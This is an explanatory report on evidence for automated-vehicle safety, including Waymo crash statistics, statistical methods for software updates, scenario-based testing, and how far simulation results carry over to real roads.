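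Counting crashes regardless of fault means researchers don't have to decide who was to blame, a judgement that often depends on one party's account. It also captures some crashes that a robotaxi provokes, for example by stopping in an unexpected place. But the hub leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the hub does not count the crash. Waymo says it excludes these crashes because police data also omit vehicles that nothing touched.

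### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, published its own comparison of driverless and human crash rates in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, its researchers read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a Poisson interval of roughly 60% to 76%.

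The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result by about half.

The IIHS chose its own method, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them because it tended to follow the operator's account.

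Crash descriptions can also omit the facts that would make a crash reportable. According to Jang, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the IIHS judged not reportable. If the same is true of Waymo's driverless crashes that were judged not reportable, counting all the police-involved ones as reportable would raise Waymo's rate from about a third of the human rate to about half, which is still a substantial advantage.

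Jang also found that, in rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Abrupt braking by the automated cars could explain part of this difference. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones.

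Insurance claims provide a further check, although Waymo collaborated on the analysis with the insurer Swiss Re. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises the results, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% against human drivers in recent car models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the advantage.

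Some critics point out that robotaxis often drive empty, and nobody can be hurt inside an empty car. Jang compared crashes above the severity threshold and found injuries in 28% of driverless-car crashes overall, 44% of crashes where the driverless car had a passenger, and 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap between the overall driverless figure and the human one. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

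The argument that empty cars explain the reduction in injuries is convincing for injuries in general but less so for serious ones, where the reduction is larger. If the cars were empty for half their miles, they had at most three serious crashes in the other half, where human drivers would have had 29. That would still be a reduction of about 90%, so empty cars can't explain most of the drop in serious injuries.

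ifeng's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) relays another caution from the IIHS: half of Waymo's crashes, but only 8% of human drivers' crashes, happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph. Slower crashes hurt people less. Waymo's adjustment for location answers part of this objection, since it compares driving in the same areas. It does not match individual streets or speeds.

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers are far too low a standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair reason for Waymo's choice of benchmark, but the resulting figures can't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

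The insurance trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data and cites the Swiss Re study, but neither includes repair costs.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known safety statistics give the distance customers' cars drive between crashes with driver assistance on and a human supervising. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, the cars would crash once every 10 million miles. Without the drivers, they would crash a thousand times as often.

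Counts of crash reports are no better as evidence of safety. Most federal crash reports about supervised driving systems involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

Miles without a supervisor would be better evidence, but in July 2026 ifeng, citing the news site Electrek, put Tesla's total at only 380,000. Even if the cars had not crashed in that distance, the upper bound on their crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. That record could not have shown that Tesla's driverless cars were as safe as human drivers, though it would not have shown that they were dangerous either.

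### From past miles to future safety

Waymo's record is evidence of how safely its cars have driven so far. Using it to predict next year's crash rate requires assuming that next year's software will be at least as safe and that the cars will drive on similar roads in similar conditions.

The hub combines crashes from all software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few in each group for reliable statistics. This can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version has five times Waymo's average rate of serious crashes but is still about four times as safe as human drivers. Over three weeks and 12 million miles, it would have a 52% chance of having no serious crashes.

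A version that drives 4 million miles a week without a serious crash needs about three and a half weeks to show that its serious crash rate is below the human benchmark. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year. Waymo replaced the version with the school bus fault after less than three months, and a version replaced that soon cannot drive enough miles to support a claim about deaths.

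Expanding the service weakens the second assumption. The hub's comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars later entered construction zones. Adding cities is a smaller change than adding freeways. Waymo points out that the results held up when it added Atlanta and airport service, and Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. That consistency makes a similar injury rate in the next city more likely, at least if that city resembles the first five.

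The five areas get little or no snow, so their record can't support a claim about driving in a Minnesota winter. A clean record in mild weather also doesn't show how quickly safety declines as conditions worsen.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. A thousand trips past the same corner in the same week provide less information than trips past a thousand corners, and a shared fault can cause several crashes on one day. In both cases, the interval understates the uncertainty. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives more cautious bounds for an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent.

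### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The strictest response to a software update is to restart the mile count from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing must use the software version the safety claim covers, and that reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learned components is probably infeasible because engineers can't explain how the models work. Restarting the count avoids false confidence, but it would discard hundreds of millions of miles after every update, however small.

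Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a middle way called conservative Bayesian inference. It starts from what an assessor believes before the car drives, perhaps because of its backup systems. The assessor states a probability *θ* that the death rate is no higher than a very low target *ε*. The method then considers every set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. For a record without deaths, this places the remaining probability just above the human rate *p*, where a dangerous car is hardest to detect. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

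*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles, the formula gives 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million miles to reach 95%, more than RAND's 275 million. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that this approach is more realistic than RAND's because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. But the result is only as reliable as that initial belief, and 90% is a lot to claim for a learned planner.

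For an update, the assessor adds a probability *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% that the new version is at least as safe as the old one requires 19 million miles of driving, because the old version's record can't rule out that the update made the car dangerous. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only the comparison to go on for the new one. Beyond a certain point, more miles driven by the old version increase the number the new version needs. They make it more likely that the old version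 was nearly perfect, and in the least favourable case, that is exactly when the new version is worse.

The same reasoning applies when the conditions change but the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

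Insurers use a simpler compromise called credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies it to automated cars in new operating conditions. In its basic form, the estimated rate is *Z* × (the fleet's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the benchmark rate), where *Z* is between 0 and 1. If *Z* is 0.6, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human benchmark of 3.77 would give an estimate of 1.9. This is a sensible way to set a price, but it doesn't prove that the crash rate in the new conditions is below any limit.

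All these methods also depend on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real hazard. They show that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even a calculation that seems cautious can give dangerously optimistic results.

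*φ*, the developer's confidence that an update has not made the car more dangerous overall, is the hardest number to justify. Claiming 99% means that, among many updates with similar evidence, at most about one in a hundred would make the car more dangerous overall. A developer could check this against its own history by counting how often the updates it expected to be harmless turned out to be so.

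## Scenario testing and the problem of coverage

A new software version has driven no miles with the public, so its developer needs other evidence before release. In a scenario test, engineers stage a difficult situation, usually in simulation, and check how the car handles it. They can test a new version in thousands of situations in a few weeks without endangering anyone. It is harder to choose the situations and to know how far good results apply to the ones left out.

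### From a sentence to a single test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail for scenarios, which much of the industry now uses. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "On a straight motorway, a slower car in the next lane cuts in just ahead of the automated car." Experts can discuss this description, but a computer can't simulate it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range.

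| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car's speed | 20–60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Other car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–50 m | 12 m |
| Other car's sideways speed | 0.3–2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Lane width | 3.5–3.75 m | 3.5 m |

A logical scenario can also include conditions, such as requiring the other car to be slower, and the probability of each parameter value in real traffic. Engineers turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains.

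Even a concrete scenario leaves out details of how vehicles move. Two cars can match all five values in the table even if one crosses the line smoothly and the other hesitates on it. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore separates scenarios that fix a few attributes from those that fix every vehicle's full trajectory. The difference can affect test results. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) tested models of human drivers in recorded traffic situations and in the same situations reduced to parameters. How much the reduction changed the results depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criterion.

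More parameters help. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) adds several and starts the scenario a few seconds before the lane change. Those seconds matter especially for a planner that uses recent camera frames, because a car that has been drifting towards the line produces different frames from one that has kept to its lane.

### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it builds a scenario library. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve.

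Engineers start with a list of road users, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals. They combine these systematically and discard combinations that can't lead to a conflict or that lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). They compare the rest with crash databases to see whether any known type of crash is missing. Police reports contain little about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers also use videos and sensor recordings of crashes and near-crashes. Finally, they add conflicts that Waymo's cars encounter in road tests.

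Moving to a new city requires new test scenarios. When Waymo prepared to move from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Engineers added scenarios with people breaking out of a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. The final set had more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, about half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

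All of these tests concern conflicts that another road user starts, so a perfect score would not have shown that the cars could handle the floods and freeway closures that led to Waymo's recalls. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* presents collision avoidance as one of several scenario programmes, but Waymo has published much less about the others.

### What counts as a pass

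Some collisions are unavoidable. If a car cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard, no driver could stop in time. "No collision" is therefore too strict as a general criterion, so testers often compare the automated car with a reference driver, a simple model of how a good human driver would react.

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It counts a collision as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it, and it offers two driver models as guidance.

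One of them uses fixed reaction times. It registers a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. It brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds. If we treat the gradual build-up of braking as an extra delay of 0.3 seconds, the gap this driver needs is roughly

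*d* = Δ*v* × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + Δ*v*²/(2 × 7.6),

where Δ*v* is the difference between the two cars' speeds. In the concrete scenario above, Δ*v* is 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so the reference driver needs about 10 metres. It has 12, which makes the collision preventable, and an automated car that hits the other one fails. With a gap of 8 metres, the collision would count as unpreventable, although UNECE expects automated cars to avoid some of these too.

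The regulation's other model anticipates. It predicts whether the two paths will cross and brakes gently in advance if they might.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large US driving study. In each, a car cut in sharply and the human driver braked to avoid a crash. The researchers reconstructed the events from video and radar, removed the human's braking and let each model respond. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

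The fixed-reaction model crashed in three of the 38 events, all of which the human drivers had survived. It didn't need to brake in four events. In the other 34 it braked a median of half a second later than the human, and it was later in 27 of them. The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and once for a car two lanes away. An automated car could match the fixed-reaction model and still be worse than ordinary drivers at handling sudden cut-ins, while matching the anticipating model may require more than a careful human could do. The sample is small and two thirds of its drivers were under 35, but young drivers should be easier to outperform, which makes the three crashes more worrying.

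All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The fixed-reaction model uses the same delay for a sudden swerve as for a slow drift, whereas people react faster to sudden events. Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), also responds sooner when a surprise unfolds more abruptly. It can swerve as well as brake, and testers count the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right. Kusano and colleagues report that NIEON would have prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in reconstructed fatal crashes where it took the responding driver's role. No human is always this attentive, so NIEON is a demanding standard in that respect. But Waymo sets NIEON's response time and can make the test stricter or easier by changing it.

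Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and compares its car with NIEON across each group, not in each scenario. In every group, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. This prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists, but results can still offset each other within a group. Suppose NIEON collides in 40 of a group's 370 scenarios and the car collides in 38. The car meets the collision requirement even if NIEON avoided a collision in 20 of those 38 scenarios.

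### Ten billion ways to cut in

The cut-in in the table has five parameters. Adding the road's friction and curvature, the rain, the light and the other vehicle's length makes ten. With ten values for each, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) concrete scenarios. At one simulation per second, one computer would take 317 years to run them. Ten thousand computers would take less than 12 days, but an eleventh parameter would raise that to almost four months, and a cut-in is only one of many functional scenarios.

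Engineers can reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination of all ten. A well-chosen set of 121 tests can do this. But those tests include at most 12% of the combinations of three values, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when rain, a low sun and a short gap coincide. Menzel and colleagues note that such methods produce tests systematically but do not establish what level of coverage would be meaningful.

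Waymo instead selects representative scenarios. Its engineers assume, for example, that when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. This assumption is sensible for a human driver and probably for a hand-written planner, but it needs testing for a learned planner, because a wide road looks different and training may have linked wide roads with faster driving.

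Coverage is the share of a list that the tests include, so it depends on which list is used. One test per functional scenario gives 100% coverage of the functional scenarios but covers almost none of the parameter combinations. Regulators face the same problem. The UN rules of June 2026 set up a shared method for validating automated cars, according to UN News (2026), but the guidance on how to apply them is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission proposal to judge coverage by four things together: the operating environment, the car's competencies, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. None of them is enough alone, according to a footnote. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal that would let assessors ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, which would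 make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for a known list.

According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), Regulation 157 describes its tests at the functional level and leaves the choice of parameters to the technical service, the organisation that carries out the approval tests.

Researchers can also check a library against events that its makers did not choose. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 conflicts from road tests in which a human specialist had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The library had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. The result shows that a careful, systematic process can overlook a common type of manoeuvre. It doesn't mean that the library lacked a quarter of everything the cars might meet, because these events were harder than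 average.

Waymo then added scenarios for the missing events, so the library now covers all 419 by construction. This doesn't show how well it covers other events, so engineers need a fresh sample each time they want to measure whether coverage has improved.

### Searching for failures

Instead of spreading tests evenly, a computer can search for the scenarios in which the car fails. For the cut-in, an optimisation program might work like this:

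1. Run a few concrete scenarios and record the smallest distance between the cars in each.
2. Change the parameters in the direction that made this distance smaller.
3. Repeat until the cars collide or the distance stops shrinking.

If the car stays 6 metres clear after a 20-metre gap and 2 metres clear after a 14-metre gap, the program will try shorter gaps and soon find the length at which the car no longer brakes in time. This may take dozens of simulations, while a full grid takes billions.

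Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, extends this to events that unfold over time. At each moment, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a small swerve by the other car or an error in a sensor reading. It receives a large reward for a collision and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance. In its simplest form, it looks for the sequence of disturbances *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ that ends in a collision and makes

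log *p*(*a*₁) + … + log *p*(*a*ₜ)

as large as possible, where *p* is the probability of each disturbance. The result is the most likely way for the car to fail, or the most likely one that the search could find.

Without some limit, these programs tend to find useless failures, such as a collision with a car that cuts in one metre ahead. A reference driver can also provide this limit. If the program is rewarded only for collisions that the reference driver avoids, it has to search for cases where the automated car drives worse than it should.

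A search can find only hazards that its parameters can describe. If nobody included a parameter for a lorry's load, the search will never reveal that the car misjudges lorries carrying ladders. In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility* (Deshmukh, Könighofer and colleagues), a report on a 2024 seminar, Selma Music of the car supplier Denso recommends optimisation for uncovering unknown hazards, but lists choosing the input parameters and designing the scenario as open problems.

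Language models can suggest new test scenarios. Engineers might give one a crash report and ask for a functional scenario with parameter ranges, then use other software to check that the scenario is physically possible and runs in the simulator. A model could also suggest unusual combinations, such as a funeral procession passing through roadworks. But its suggestions depend on what people have written about driving, and they don't come with reliable estimates of how likely each scenario is.

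### Estimating how often failures occur

The number of failures a search finds does not measure risk. Suppose a search finds 500 failures in one car, all in cut-ins so extreme that the fleet would meet one every billion miles. It finds three failures in another car, all in a situation that occurs every 10,000 miles. The second car is far more dangerous. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a car is safe either, because it may not have covered the situations in which the car fails.

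Similarly, a car that fails 3% of a fixed scenario library won't necessarily crash in 3% of conflicts on the road. Waymo concentrates on scenarios that NIEON might either pass or fail, since very easy and impossible ones don't distinguish good driving from bad. Kusano and colleagues don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, and they say the tests are not meant to estimate a crash rate.

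To estimate a collision rate, engineers need to know how likely each scenario is. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates the probability distribution of a scenario's parameters from data and draws random scenarios from that distribution. The share of these scenarios that end in a collision is an estimate of the collision probability. This works well for common failures but is slow for rare ones.

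Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is tight, and the car fails in 20% of tight cut-ins and in no others. It then fails in 2 out of 100,000 cut-ins. Engineers would need to simulate five million cut-ins to see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate with a margin of error of roughly 20%.

Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer. Engineers deliberately run too many dangerous scenarios and then correct for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate after *N* tests is

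(1/*N*) Σ 1[fail(*x*)] *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The term 1[fail(*x*)] is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *p*/*q* gives a failure little weight if its scenario is much more common in the tests than in real traffic.

In the example, engineers could make half of the simulated cut-ins tight. Each failure would then have a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 simulations, about 500 cut-ins would be tight, and the car would fail in about 100 of them. The estimate would be 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. The margin of error would be about the same as before, with one five-thousandth as many simulations.

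The best-known demonstration for automated driving is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Feng and colleagues, who trained simulated cars to drive normally most of the time but make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. They weighted the results to correct for this, so that the estimated crash rate stayed correct. Ordinary training struggled because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed those moments from the training data. They reported evaluations between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with normal simulated traffic, and also tested a real car on tracks with virtual traffic around it.

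The speed-up depends on knowing where failures are likely. Suppose the car also fails whenever the vehicle cutting in tows an unlit trailer. Such trailers appear in one real cut-in in 100,000, but the engineers didn't expect them to matter, so they appear in only one simulated cut-in in a million. The true failure rate is now 3 in 100,000. A run of 1,000 simulations will almost certainly include no trailers, so the estimate remains 2 in 100,000 and its margin of error doesn't account for the missed failures. If a trailer does appear, that one failure has a weight of 10 and makes the estimate more than 300 times too high.

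The estimate also depends on an accurate *p*. If tight cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers think, the estimate is too low by a factor of three, however many simulations they run. The rarest scenarios matter most here, and recordings contain the fewest examples of them. The automated car can also change *p*, because people cut in more often when a car leaves long gaps.

Search and importance sampling work well together because a search can show where *q* should put more tests. Engineers still have to spread some tests over the rest of the range in case the search missed something.

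### When the same scenario looks different

A scenario file may specify a lorry that cuts in at 40 km/h with a gap of 12 metres. It usually does not specify the lorry's colour, the advertisement on its side or the angle of the sun. A planner that receives a list of objects never gets most of these details, but a large end-to-end model receives all of them in its camera images. A model trained on language may also react to words. If the lorry is carrying road signs, a visible stop sign in its load might make the car brake on a motorway.

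The outcome of a test therefore depends on the scenario *x*, its appearance *z* and, for planners that sample their trajectories, the random noise *u*. Testing a scenario with one appearance and one draw of noise gives a single value of fail(*x*, *z*, *u*). If the car fails in 5% of the possible renderings of a cut-in, engineers need 59 renderings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running 59 renderings of every scenario in a library of 13,000 takes 767,000 simulations.

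Kusano and colleagues decided not to test every variation in an object's appearance, because they said doing so could make the library hundreds or thousands of times larger. They rely on separate tests of the perception system to argue that the car would respond in the same way to different versions of the same object. That argument is reasonable if the planner acts on the perception system's output. It is much weaker for an end-to-end model, whose trajectory may depend on image features that no perception test measures.

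The researchers varied one aspect of appearance by running the entire library again with simulated light fog. They also ran the same software on the same scenarios about ten times to measure how much the results varied. The number of collisions in a group usually shifted by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370. The number of serious-injury events usually shifted by no more than 0.6%. These differences come from details such as the order in which software modules receive messages. The repeated runs don't show how much results would vary for a planner that samples its trajectories, or how any planner would respond to a differently painted lorry.

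Engineers can measure both effects by running each scenario with, say, ten renderings and five random seeds per rendering. If the car brakes with only some of the seeds on identical images, the difference comes from sampling. The lorry's appearance is responsible if changing it from white to red changes the car's behaviour, and the car behaves the same with every seed for each colour. A thousand scenarios would take 50,000 simulations. The results would still cover only the kinds of variation the engineers chose, and they would depend on the renderings being realistic enough for the model to respond as it would to real camera images.

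Appearance also makes importance sampling harder. Engineers can estimate the probability of a 12-metre gap from traffic recordings, but nobody has a comparable distribution for everything that might be written on a lorry.

### Comparing versions and retesting known hazards

Despite these problems, engineers can still use scenario tests to compare two software versions, because they can run both on the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 13,000 scenarios and the new one fails 180. If engineers had tested each version on its own random set of scenarios, a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. With the same set, they might find that the new version passes 30 scenarios that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

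Engineers can rerun each of the ten new failures to rule out random variation, watch it and look for the cause. Waymo prefers a fixed library for approving releases because scores would not be comparable if a search picked different scenarios for each version. It uses other methods to discover new hazards.

Someone still has to interpret changes in the results. In one comparison that Kusano and colleagues describe, a new version had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour to be more cautious and, since the scenario group still met its criterion, made no changes. Waymo may well have been right, but a higher collision count is awkward to explain away, and outsiders can't check the decision without the scenarios.

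Scenario tests also help keep known faults from returning. After a car drives past a stopped school bus, engineers can recreate the encounter, vary the bus's position and the timing of its lights, and run all the variations on every later version of the software. Such tests might have caught Waymo's faulty update of August 2025 if they had included cases where the car could seem to be in the bus's way.

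Developers of a learned planner will also want to add such scenarios to its training data. They then need to keep some variations out of training, because a model trained on the exact test scenario may pass it and still fail when the bus is parked around a bend.

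## Simulation and whether its results carry over to the road

Developers run most scenario tests in simulation. Passing such a test is evidence of how the driving model will behave on the road only if the simulated images, traffic and vehicle affect it as the real ones would. Simulators distort different things depending on whether they replay recordings, rebuild real streets in 3D, or use a learned model to generate new scenes.

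### Replaying a recorded drive

The simplest simulators replay a log, which is a recording of a real drive. Every other road user follows its recorded path, whatever the tested car does.

Suppose a human driver passed a row of parked vans at 50 km/h with another car 20 metres behind. A more careful driving model slows to 30 km/h. The replayed car behind keeps its speed and hits the tested car about four seconds later, although a real driver would have braked in time. Replay can also hide a danger, because a cyclist who waited in the log when the human driver signalled a turn will also wait for a model that turns without signalling. *AETHER* (2026), which presents a simulator with reactive traffic, reports that log replay systematically leads testers to blame the planner for collisions that the simulation caused.

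Recorded camera images are also a problem because they show the street only from the human driver's path. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, avoids this by having the planner produce a single trajectory, with no further input about what happens next. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) notes that such a test can't reveal how errors build up.

The scoring can also go wrong. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) tested a program that drives straight ahead with no information about the route or other road users. In one set-up of the NAVSIM benchmark, it scored 79.6, while the recorded human driving scored 74.0. NAVSIM counts a failed check as a pass if the human driver also failed it. The human driving failed so many checks in this set-up that most of the program's failures to stay on the road or in its lane counted as passes.

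### Rebuilding a real street

Neural reconstruction lets the tested car leave the recorded path. The most common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. An algorithm adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until pictures of them match the recorded camera images. A computer can then render the street from places the recording car never went.

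NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim renders camera images and sends them to the driving model, which returns a trajectory. A controller steers the simulated car along the start of that trajectory, and the cycle repeats from the car's new position. NVIDIA has published more than 1,500 reconstructed scenes, each about 20 seconds long.

In the AlpaSim tests that *Alpamayo-R1* describes, the other road users still followed their recorded paths and did not react to the tested car, which is also a weakness of log replay. NVIDIA has since released a learned traffic model whose road users do react, as *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains.

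Reconstruction works less well as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the cameras never captured some of what would be visible from its new position, such as the far side of a parked van. To limit the effect of faulty images, *Alpamayo-R1* ignored any event in which the car was more than 4 metres from the recorded path. NVIDIA's public AlpaSim competition in 2026 instead gave a car zero for any scene in which it strayed more than 4 metres from the human driver's path, according to *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), a report on one of the entries.

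A car that swerves 5 metres and then hits something loses no points under the first rule, while a car that makes a safe detour around a burning vehicle can score zero under the second. Unusual hazards often require a car to move far from where the human drove, and neither rule makes it possible to judge such manoeuvres.

### Generating a street that never existed

A generative world model learns from video how scenes look and change. It then produces new images in response to the car's actions, without needing a recording of the street it simulates.

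Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo says engineers can control it in three ways. They can specify the car's actions, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going where it had yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what the car's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

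Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where reconstructions break down. But a generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong. The water might reflect laser pulses in a way that real water doesn't, or a car ahead might slow down without its brake lights coming on. Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on real roads.

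Generated video can also distort timing. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that can replace the reconstructed images in AlpaSim. With four cameras, it generates video in blocks of 16 frames, and the car's behaviour during a block must be fixed before the block begins. At 30 frames per second, a block lasts 0.53 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels almost 6 metres. If a pedestrian steps out at the start of a block, the car can't respond until the next one. This delay alone is as long as the reaction time assumed in the earlier pedestrian example.

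### Two scores for the same models

NVIDIA tests its Alpamayo models in both open and closed loop. Its main open-loop score, minADE₆, uses six trajectories per recorded scene. The error of a trajectory is the average distance between its 64 waypoints and the positions that the human's car reached over the next 6.4 seconds. Only the smallest of the six errors counts:

minADE₆ = average over scenes of min₍ₖ₌₁,…,₆₎ (1/64) Σₜ |*p̂*ₖ,ₜ − *p*ₜ|,

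where *p̂*ₖ,ₜ is waypoint *t* of trajectory *k* and *p*ₜ is the recorded position at that time.

The closed-loop AlpaSim score is a distance in kilometres:

AlpaSim score = total distance driven / number of events.

An event is a close encounter with another road user or a departure from the road. A second version of the score leaves out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, such as those in which another vehicle came up from behind. NVIDIA reports the following results without specifying which version it used:

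| | Alpamayo 2 Super | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 10 billion |
| minADE₆, 1,434 difficult samples (lower is better) | 0.911 m | 0.916 m |
| AlpaSim score, 913 scenes (higher is better) | 1.50 ± 0.13 km | 1.37 ± 0.10 km |

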